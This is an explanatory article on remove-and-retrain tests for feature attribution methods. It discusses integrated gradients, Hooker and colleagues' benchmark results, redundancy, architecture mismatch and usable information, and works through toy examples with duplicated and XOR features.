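# Unchanged Accuracy After Retraining: Is the Attribution Method Wrong or Unsuited to the Architecture?

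## What does a remove-and-retrain test measure?

An attribution method scores each feature of an input for its influence on one prediction of a trained model. The features are words or pieces of words in a text model and usually pixels in an image classifier. A clinician might use the scores to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use them to find the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). There are dozens of attribution methods, and they need to be tested because they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

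In a remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, the experimenter deletes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the method picked out the features that mattered, accuracy should fall a lot. Often it barely changes, and it is hard to say why.

### Scores for input features

The simplest attribution method is the plain gradient. For a model $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the score of feature $i$ is

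$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes a little. The weakness of this score shows up in a network with a single input, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use as their example: $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and the only feature in the model gets a score of zero even though it is the whole reason that the output is 1 and not 0.

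Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say), and ends at the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with $x'=0$ and $x=2$, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives a score of 1. This score equals the change in output between baseline and input. For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the IG scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called "completeness".

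Completeness does not make the scores unique, because they also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the example $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives each feature ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Both results are correct relative to their baselines.

Correct attribution scores are usually called "faithful", meaning that they reflect what the explained model (the trained model whose predictions the attribution describes) relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a heatmap that highlights the cow is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated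 as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be inaccurate somewhere. They reject human judgment as a test of faithfulness because anyone who could see whether a heatmap matched the model's workings would not need the heatmap.

Without known correct explanations to compare against, researchers rely on experiments instead, and these do not all measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

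### Deletion without retraining

The obvious experiment is to take away the high-scoring features and watch the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked this out for images. They ranked small regions of each image by score, overwrote 9 × 9 blocks of pixels with random values, most relevant first, and recorded the classifier's output $f$ after every step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, their summary figure is

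$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big\rangle ,$$

the average loss of output over the sequence, with the angle brackets for an average over images. A larger value means a steeper fall and hence, on this reasoning, a better ranking. They used 100 steps, which overwrites 15.7% of an image, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and compared every ranking with a random order. The classifiers themselves stayed unchanged throughout.

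A later version of the test, in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed and takes the area under the curve, with a small area counting as good. The test is still used today. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, checks IG scores by setting the top-ranked inputs to their training mean and tracking how the prediction changes.

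The deletion test takes little compute and is run on the model being explained. But a photograph with a hundred squares of noise in it resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on that the output may drop only because the network never saw such an image in training. They reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

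Choosing the replacement value carefully does not solve the problem. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier fills in the detail from the surroundings, while plain grey patches can introduce evidence of their own. (Their example comes from the reverse test, which adds pixels to an empty canvas. The classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon.) *Back to the Baseline* (2025) measures this trade-off and finds that the replacement values that remove information most effectively also push images out of the training distribution fastest.

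Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, do not accept that this makes a drop ambiguous. They point out that for one fixed model the cause is clear, since replacing the features changed the prediction. They object instead that the model's response to the replacement is partly arbitrary. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the tester "removes" a word by putting a special mask symbol in its place. That symbol never occurred in training for the task, so no data shaped the model's response to it. The response depends largely on things like the random initial weights, so every importance score computed from it depends on them too. This seems the better objection, because although the drop is real, part of it reflects how the model happens to behave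 on inputs for which it had no training, and few people who ask which features matter want to know that.

### Removal with retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a procedure called ROAR, which deals with the unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model on inputs like them.

1. Train a model on the original data. This is the explained model.
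2. With the attribution method under test, score every feature of every input, in the training set and the test set alike.
3. In each image, replace the top-scoring share $t$ of the pixels with the mean value of their colour channel. Every image loses its own top pixels, so the holes sit in different places from one image to the next.
4. Train a new model of the same architecture on the altered training set, starting from random initial weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. This is the retrained model.
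5. Repeat for several values of $t$, and several times for each value, since two training runs on identical data give slightly different models.
6. Do all of this again with pixels chosen at random. The resulting accuracy is the random baseline.

Retraining matters because a patch of average colour becomes uninformative only once a network has adjusted to such patches by training on a million images full of them. Any remaining loss of accuracy should then be due to the removed information rather than to the patches being unfamiliar.

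The same reasoning applies to other kinds of data. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes a version for text that removes the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the words by score, retrains the model each time, and compares the result with removing the same number of random words. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked words should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

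ROAR measures how well a fresh network of a given architecture can predict the label from what remains of the input, including the gaps left by removal. The explained model is used only to produce the ranking. Inferring faithfulness from the result requires a further argument that if the explained model relied on certain pixels, those pixels carried information about the label, so a new model trained without them should predict less accurately. That argument has a gap or two. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework because it intervenes on the model, whereas the framework covers measures that query a fixed one. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, adds in its catalogue of explanation metrics that retraining tests assess how informative a method's selected features are on average, not the explanation of any single input.

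In keep-and-retrain (KAR), the experimenter instead keeps only the top-scoring share of each image, overwrites the rest, and retrains. A good ranking should then preserve accuracy. Hooker and colleagues describe KAR in their appendix. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) abbreviates it to KEAR.

### The results that started the puzzle

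After a trial on a small artificial dataset, Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on a large scale. They used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network for image classification, and three datasets: ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs of many subjects), Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 photographs of dishes). They evaluated 18 attribution methods and variants, which they call estimators, at removal shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Including the KAR runs, this produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

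In the random baseline, networks retrained on ImageNet pictures with 90% of the pixels overwritten at random still reached 63.53% accuracy, against 76.68% on clean data. The spread over five runs was 0.13 points. The original network, tested on the same kind of damaged images without retraining, scored 0.5%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points that a deletion test would have recorded as lost. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar inputs can cause most of the accuracy loss in a deletion test, at least when the holes are scattered over the whole image. It also means that a random tenth of the pixels is enough for most of the task, which leaves less room than one might expect for an attribution method to show an advantage.

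Three of the attribution methods were "base estimators", in the paper's terms: the plain gradient, IG (with a black image as baseline and 25 points along the path), and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network's ReLU units. In an ordinary deletion test, all three appeared to work, because accuracy fell fast. With retraining, they lowered accuracy less than random removal did, and the gap was widest at 90% removal. At that level, even a Sobel filter, which marks edges in an image without using any model, lowered accuracy more than any of the three.

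| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
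| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

*Test accuracy in per cent after retraining, mean of five runs for the altered datasets, from Hooker and colleagues. Under ROAR, lower means a better ranking.*

When 30% or more of the input was removed, every base estimator lowered accuracy less than random removal did. At 10%, guided backpropagation lowered it slightly more than random removal on all three datasets, by 1.64 points on Birdsnap and by well under a point on the other two. The paper's text omits this exception and describes the base estimators as worse than random removal at every share.

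SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the last two rows of the table, brought ImageNet accuracy down to about 10%. Classic SmoothGrad failed as badly as the base methods, and on gradients and IG it did worse than a single noiseless score. All three methods start from 15 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added, and a score $g_j$ for every pixel in every copy $j$. Classic SmoothGrad averages the $g_j$, SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares $g_j^2$, and VarGrad takes the variance of the $g_j$. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same scores wherever the mean is small. Hooker and colleagues found that it was small in many images.

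Squaring matters because a ranking by signed scores puts the pixels with the most negative scores last, below those with scores near zero. ROAR therefore removes them last, even though they count strongly against the predicted class. Squaring moves them to the top. When Hooker and colleagues tried squaring on its own, without noisy copies, the base methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random, and guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 points with 90% of pixels removed. The sign therefore accounts for part of the failure, but not for the large effect of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. A further clue in the paper is that these two tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods scatter their deletions over the picture. The paper leaves the explanation to future work.

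The basic finding held up when Cai and colleagues ran ROAR on three smaller image datasets with three other convolutional networks, removing 90% of the features. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy after retraining was 97.02% with IG-guided removal, compared with 78.62% with random removal and 99.04% on clean data. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad also did worse than random on every dataset. The only near-tie was IG on STL-10, a set of small photographs, where accuracy was 60.66%, compared with 60.19% for random removal.

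The results differ under KAR, which Hooker and colleagues thought distinguished poorly between methods because all of them scored within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues call that verdict misleading. They argue that the estimators that made ROAR look so discriminating were the ones that discard the sign, so the comparison mixed two kinds of ranking. In their own KAR runs, all three methods beat the random baseline on all three datasets, and IG came first each time.

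The original tables lend Cai and colleagues some support. In the KAR test, Hooker's group kept the top tenth of each Birdsnap image by IG score, and retraining gave 62.64% accuracy, compared with 37.24% for a random tenth. In the ROAR test, removing the top 90% left the bottom tenth, which gave 60.30%. Both ends of the IG ranking were far more useful to a new network than a random sample of pixels. The two tests therefore disagree about IG on this dataset, since it looks good under KAR and worse than random under ROAR.

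VarGrad shows the opposite pattern on ImageNet. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing the top 10% under any other gradient-based ranking, yet a network trained on only those pixels reached 53.38% accuracy, ten points below one trained on a random 10%. On the other two datasets, training on VarGrad's top 10% did beat training on a random 10%. Being important to remove and being sufficient to keep are evidently different properties, but a single score per pixel has to represent both.

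The test remains popular despite this. Sarpong and Commey rate retraining among the more defensible checks of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, and they see the computation it requires as its main drawback. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) observe in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR is widely used but its validity has been studied much less.

### Two kinds of flat result

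"Accuracy did not fall" can mean either of two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Unchanged accuracy can mean that accuracy after retraining stays near the original. The clearest case in the benchmark is SmoothGrad applied to IG on Birdsnap. With half of the pixels removed, the retrained networks scored 66.65%, matching the clean-data accuracy to two decimal places. Removing half of the pixels at random lowered accuracy to 51.10%.

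It can also mean that accuracy falls, but no further than it does under random removal. With the plain gradient on ImageNet at 90% removal, accuracy ended at 66.75%, ten points below the clean figure, but random removal lowered it more.

If accuracy after retraining matches the original, the remaining inputs are enough for a new network of this kind to do the task. This is little evidence about the ranking until one knows the effect of random removal, because any ranking would give the same result if the inputs were repetitive enough. The original accuracy is also not always the right baseline, since randomly overwriting just 10% of the pixels on ImageNet already lowered accuracy by four points.

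A result no better than the random baseline does concern the ranking, but it covers two different situations. A ranking unrelated to the images or the model would match the baseline, within noise. IG on Birdsnap landed 22 points above it, which is too far for noise to explain. Something about the IG scores must have consistently directed the deletions to pixels that a new network could spare, or left holes in a pattern that was easier to work around. "No better than random" is therefore a misleading summary of a curve so far above the random one, although it is true as a verdict on the benchmark.

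Either kind of flatness could arise because the method misidentified which pixels the explained model uses, because the method does not suit the architecture, because other pixels carry the same information, or because the pattern of removed pixels itself reveals the label. The accuracy figure is the same in each case.

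## What can it mean when accuracy does not fall?

When accuracy does not fall after removal and retraining, Hooker and colleagues see two possible explanations. The removed inputs may have been uninformative to the model, in which case the test has correctly shown that the ranking was bad. Or they may have been redundant because other inputs carry the same information, in which case the ranking may have been good.

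An input can be "uninformative to the model" even when it carries information about the label, if the model cannot use that information. This happens, for example, when a feature has a non-linear relation to the output and the model is linear. Suppose that a patient is at risk when body temperature is either too high or too low. A linear model can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with temperature, so it learns almost nothing from this feature. An attribution that ranked temperature first would be wrong about that model, even though temperature matters medically. Unchanged accuracy after retraining would correctly indicate this error.

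Hooker's group expected redundancy to be visible in the accuracy curve if features are removed at several levels. In their artificial dataset, 4 of 16 features carry a hidden signal $z$, the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and all the features share a much larger noise term. They fitted a least-squares model and removed features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Accuracy stayed flat until all twelve useless features were gone, and then fell sharply. A group of redundant features should produce a similar curve, with a plateau while enough of them survive and a sharp fall when the last ones are removed. The same shape can therefore come from a terrible ranking or from a good ranking of redundant features, and with photographs nobody knows in advance where the fall should occur.

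*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* concludes that ROAR has only two outcomes. If the retrained models do significantly worse than under random removal, the attribution method is "to some degree faithful". If they don't, its faithfulness is unknown. The paper's example is a film review that calls the movie great and then adds that the writer really liked it. A model may well have relied on "great", and a faithful method will then put that word first. With "great" masked, a retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked". (The paper's remedy is to recompute the scores after every round of removal.)

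This seems right about unchanged accuracy, but it slightly overstates what a drop shows. A drop shows that the ranking found inputs with information about the label, but not necessarily the inputs the model used. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested attribution methods without retraining, using artificial series in which they knew which values were informative. They replaced the highest-ranked values with fresh draws from the original distribution, so that the altered series would still resemble the data the model was trained on. They too thought unchanged accuracy could mean either that the method had picked the wrong values or that the model could predict just as well without the right ones. But the methods that produced the largest drops in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall when scored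 against the known informative values.

### More explanations than two

Cai and colleagues attribute the problem to ROAR's criterion for a good method. If $N$ is the full set of features and $S$ the highest-scoring subset, the remainder $N \setminus S$ should contain almost no information about the label. A faithful method can meet this criterion only if the explained model has learned every relevant feature, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A model that underfits misses some relevant features, and redundancy can leave others unused. The sign problem from the original benchmark also contributes, because features with strongly negative scores are not removed and help the retrained model.

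Accuracy can also stay the same because of leakage, where the retrained model predicts the label from the pattern of removed features rather than from the features that remain.

The experiment may also be too weak to show a real drop. This is not much of a worry on ImageNet, where training runs differ by a fraction of a point, but it is a concern with small datasets or unstable training. On the third task of bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering stories, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* reports 81% accuracy for the language model RoBERTa before any masking, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to about 88%. On medical records labelled for anaemia, one gradient-based method earned a summary score of 8.8%, with an interval from −14% to 31.5%, where zero means no better than random and higher is better. With an interval that wide, "not significantly better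 than random" is compatible with a fairly good method and with one that is worse than random. These figures come from the paper's recursive version of ROAR, but plain ROAR has the same difficulty.

A flat result therefore has at least six possible explanations:

- The attribution is unfaithful, because the explained model did not depend on the removed features.
- The features were redundant, and the retrained model used substitutes.
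- The scores were right, but sorting them by sign left strong negative evidence in place.
- The pattern of removal leaked the label.
- Accuracy did fall relative to the right comparison, but the experiment had too few runs or too little test data to show it.
- The attribution method, the model and the test do not fit together, which people call architecture mismatch.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. In particular, if there is evidence of redundancy, the attribution method may still have picked the wrong features, because the test could not have revealed the error.

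### Three kinds of architecture mismatch

Saying "the method does not suit this architecture" may excuse the attribution, depending on which of three situations the speaker means.

One explanation is that the architecture cannot use the feature that the attribution identifies as important, as with the linear model and the thermometer. The feature is predictive in the data, but the attribution is wrong about the model, which does not use it. This is unlikely with the plain gradient of a linear model, because that gradient is the model's weights. It can happen when the scores come from a stronger model of the same data, or when the method gives credit to correlated features.

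Accuracy may also stay unchanged because the method relies on a property that this architecture lacks, which makes its scores wrong here even if they are excellent elsewhere. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) sorts attribution methods by their assumptions. Gradient methods need gradients that behave smoothly. Class activation mapping, which highlights image regions by weighting a network's internal feature maps, needs a final layer that still has a spatial layout. Attention rollout, which follows the attention weights through a transformer, needs standard attention weights and a special token that collects the evidence for the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network as shares of "relevance", needs a separate rule for each type of module. Methods that only perturb the input and observe the output make the fewest assumptions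 but usually require the most computation.

A little calculus shows how such an assumption can fail. Take Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms, scaling the input by a positive number $c$ scales the output too, so $F(cx) = cF(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = F(x).$$

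The scores add up to the output, a property that this literature calls conservation. Now suppose that the network first rescales its input to a standard size, so that $F(cx) = F(x)$. The same differentiation gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = 0,$$

whatever the output is. Transformers contain many normalization layers that do something close to this. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found two components of the transformer that break conservation, and *LibraGrad* (2024) generalises the diagnosis: classical convolutional networks keep the flow of gradients balanced because they are locally affine (a straight-line function around almost any input), while several parts of a transformer upset the balance. A total of zero does not prove that the ranking is wrong, and ROAR uses only the ranking. It does remove the reason for reading the scores as shares of the prediction. Comparisons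 across architectures suggest that the worry is real, since Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that rankings of methods established on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

The remaining kind of mismatch is full recovery, where the retrained network learns so much from what is left that even a correct attribution produces no visible drop in accuracy. ResNet-50's results on a random tenth of the pixels show how far recovery can go. Full recovery overlaps with redundancy in the data, but it also requires an architecture that can use scattered surviving pixels, and a weaker network might fail on the same pictures. Something similar happens without retraining. In the HiLRP benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found modern vision transformers so robust to masking that a standard masking-based faithfulness score was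 indistinguishable from noise.

With an unusable feature or a failed assumption, the architecture explains why the scores are wrong, but they are still wrong and would mislead anyone who relied on them to understand this model. Unchanged accuracy stops being evidence against the attribution only with full recovery, and even then it is not evidence in the attribution's favour.

### Usable information

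Several of these explanations depend on what a certain kind of network can extract from the data, which ordinary information theory does not measure. Shannon's mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to a reader without the key.

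Xu's group therefore starts from a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, which they call a predictive family. It might contain all logistic regressions on the given inputs, or all networks with the ResNet-50 architecture. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability $f[x](y)$ for every label $y$. The best loss that the family can achieve is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

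where the infimum is the lowest average loss that members of the family reach or approach. Usable information is the improvement over having no input at all:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. The definition requires that every predictor be able to ignore its input, so an extra input can never make prediction worse. If $\mathcal V$ contains all functions, usable information equals mutual information.

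To estimate it, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model on the real inputs and another on empty inputs, and compare their losses on held-out data. ROAR has much the same structure. Write $M_a(X)$ for the input after masking the features that attribution $a$ ranks highest. Measured in loss instead of accuracy, the ROAR drop is

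$$\Delta_{\mathcal V}(a) = H_{\mathcal V}\big(Y \mid M_a(X)\big) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

the change in the family's best achievable loss. In the comparison with random removal, the loss on the original data cancels:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal V}(a) - \Delta_{\mathcal V}(\text{random}) = H_{\mathcal V}\big(Y \mid M_a(X)\big) - H_{\mathcal V}\big(Y\mid M_{\text{random}}(X)\big).$$

The explained model enters this expression only through the ranking $a$.

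If the experimenter removes the same features $S$ from every input, as one might with a table of patient data, the drop is what *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) calls conditional usable information. It measures what $S$ adds to a prediction that already uses all the other features. Hewitt's group estimates it by replacing the missing part with a constant, much as ROAR replaces removed pixels with the mean colour. Redundant features add nothing to the others, so their drop is zero by definition.

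With images, the method removes different pixels from each one, and accuracy can even rise after retraining. Choosing which pixels to remove is a computation on the image, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. If a trained classifier helped choose the mask, the label may be easier to predict from the masked image than from the original.

An experiment only approximates these quantities. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks with more data and grows with a more complex model family. Accuracy is also less sensitive than loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten epochs on pairs of sentences, the estimate of usable information was lowest at the end, when accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probability to the correct label long before they started choosing wrong ones. The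 cause was overfitting rather than removal, but loss could also rise in a ROAR test while accuracy stays the same.

### True to the model or true to the data

Usable information describes a family of models, while faithfulness is a claim about one trained function. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example in which two systems have the same one bit of usable information relative to the same family, but one makes no errors in use and the other is wrong half the time. The second system makes errors because it is not the best member of the family, which can use that information.

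Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, write down both notions for a subset $S$ of the features and a loss $\ell$:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb E\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big], \qquad v(S) = \min_{\hat y}\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat y, Y)\big] - \min_{g}\mathbb E\big[\ell(g(X_S), Y)\big].$$

In the left-hand formula, $f$ is the trained model, $f_S$ is its average output given only the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output given no features. The right-hand formula does not involve $f$ and instead uses the best possible predictor $g$ for each subset. ROAR is closer to the right-hand formula because it trains a new predictor for each altered dataset, though it picks that predictor from one architecture rather than from all functions.

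Sometimes people want to know how much the best achievable predictive performance would drop without a feature. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's importance this way. Williamson and colleagues object that a very predictive feature can otherwise look unimportant just because it plays a small part in one particular algorithm. But for someone who wants to know how that algorithm works, the low importance is correct.

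Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same divide inside a single attribution method. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, credits each feature with its average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the features. Computing it requires deciding what the model outputs when some features are hidden. The observational version fills in the hidden features with values that are likely given the known ones, while the interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones.

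The choice between interventional and observational Shapley values matters when features are correlated. Chen's group trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index (BMI). The interventional Shapley value for BMI was zero, as it should be for a feature the model never receives. The observational value was nonzero because BMI is correlated with the features the model uses.

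The paper recommends neither the interventional nor the observational ranking for every purpose. In a simulation with loan applicants, resetting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster with the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant would care about lowering that predicted risk. Another test simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, which matters more to a biologist looking for genes to study than which of them the model kept.

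Papers that use ROAR tend to move from claiming that features are discriminative to claiming that the model relies on them. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the steepest fall in accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to about 30% with half the pixels removed. It concludes that the method best identifies the discriminative features "essential for the model's decision-making process". The result is good evidence that the features are discriminative. But as Hase and colleagues observe about evaluation with a separate model, such scores may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task.

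### Two copies of one feature

A constructed example shows how much the two claims can differ. Feature 1 equals the label, feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, and feature 3 is an unrelated coin flip. The model being explained uses only feature 1 and gets every case right.

A faithful attribution ranks feature 1 first. A model retrained without feature 1 uses the copy and still scores 100%. A hopeless attribution ranks the coin flip first, and retraining without the coin flip also gives 100%, as does retraining without a randomly chosen feature. The result is flat in both senses, and it doesn't distinguish the faithful attribution from the hopeless one. Covert and colleagues make the same point about studies that retrain without one feature at a time, in which two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant, however predictive they are.

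When two features are removed, ROAR distinguishes the attributions but ranks them in the wrong order. An interventional Shapley value gives all the credit to feature 1 and ties the other two at zero, so the second feature to remove is picked at random. Feature 2, the copy of feature 1, remains half the time, and accuracy averages 75%. An observational Shapley value splits the credit equally between features 1 and 2, so both are removed and accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR therefore rates the observational attribution higher, even though that attribution gives half the credit to a feature the explained model never uses.

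For models that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues suggest first masking the inputs the model is known to ignore, then retraining. This works here, since with feature 2 masked from the start, removing feature 1 lowers accuracy to 50%, and removing the coin flip leaves it at 100%. They say ordinary linear models and deep networks don't need this precaution. That seems too optimistic, since a deep network can also end up using only one of two equivalent cues. Applying the precaution to a deep network would also require knowing which inputs it ignores, which is what the attribution was supposed to reveal.

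Keep-and-retrain can detect an attribution that wrongly names the coin flip, because a model retrained on only that feature scores 50%. But features 1 and 2 have identical columns of data, so no retraining test can show that an attribution has named feature 2 instead of feature 1. Changing one of the two features alone and observing the output of the model being explained would show whether the model uses that feature.

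### A label that needs two features at once

The architecture made no difference in the copy example, but it does when the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two features. Let features 1 and 2 be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1. The label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree, so $y = -x_1x_2$. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. Feature 3 equals the label 75% of the time, whatever the values of features 1 and 2.

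Logistic regression predicts the probability of a positive label as $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. It gives the XOR pair zero weight because of a symmetry in the data. Flipping the signs of features 1 and 2 in every example preserves their product, so the labels and the distribution of the data stay the same. If $(w_1, w_2)$ were the best weights, $(-w_1, -w_2)$ would therefore be just as good. But the loss is strictly convex here and has a single minimum, so both weights must be zero. The model uses only feature 3, with a weight of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and is right 75% of the time. A small neural network with a hidden layer can represent the product of features 1 and 2 and gets every case right.

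| Features removed | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 100 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 |
| Two at random | 58.3 | 58.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent after retraining, assuming unlimited data.*

An attribution that ranks features 1 and 2 above feature 3 is unfaithful as an explanation of the logistic regression, which cannot use features 1 and 2. Accuracy stays at 75% after retraining, which correctly reflects this. The same attribution is faithful as an explanation of the neural network, whose accuracy falls by 25 points.

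The pair has one bit of mutual information with the label, whether the model is a logistic regression or a neural network. For logistic regression, the best loss is 0.81 bits with or without the pair, so the pair's usable information is zero. For the neural network, removing the pair raises the best loss from 0 to 0.81 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that data that encode a label in a highly non-linear form can contain much information about the label but little that a linear predictor can use. The retrained model should therefore have the same architecture as the explained one. Someone who checked the neural network's attribution by retraining logistic regressions would get 75% accuracy with and without the pair and wrongly conclude that the pair did not matter.

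Which linear rule is best also depends on the loss. A linear rule tuned for accuracy can make some use of the pair. For example, predicting +1 when $x_3 - \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) > \tfrac12$ is right 81.25% of the time. Logistic regression does not produce this rule because it minimises log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence.

In the last row of the table, ROAR can rate a faithful attribution as worse than random. Removing the two features that the faithful attribution for the neural network ranks highest lowers accuracy by 25 points, to 75%. Removing two features at random lowers it further, to an average of 58.3%, because this leaves feature 3 a third of the time, for 75% accuracy, and otherwise leaves half of the XOR pair, for 50%. If the experimenter removes only one feature, the order reverses, with 75% accuracy without feature 1 and an average of 83.3% without a random feature.

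## Can other features stand in for the ones removed?

In photographs, other features can usually stand in for the ones removed. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), which presented an early version of the ROAR benchmark, Hooker and colleagues overwrote a random 99% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. A network trained on the altered pictures still reached 45.40% accuracy on a task with a thousand classes.

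As the example with two copies of one feature showed, redundant features can make a faithful attribution look useless, because the retrained network learns to use features that the explained model ignored.

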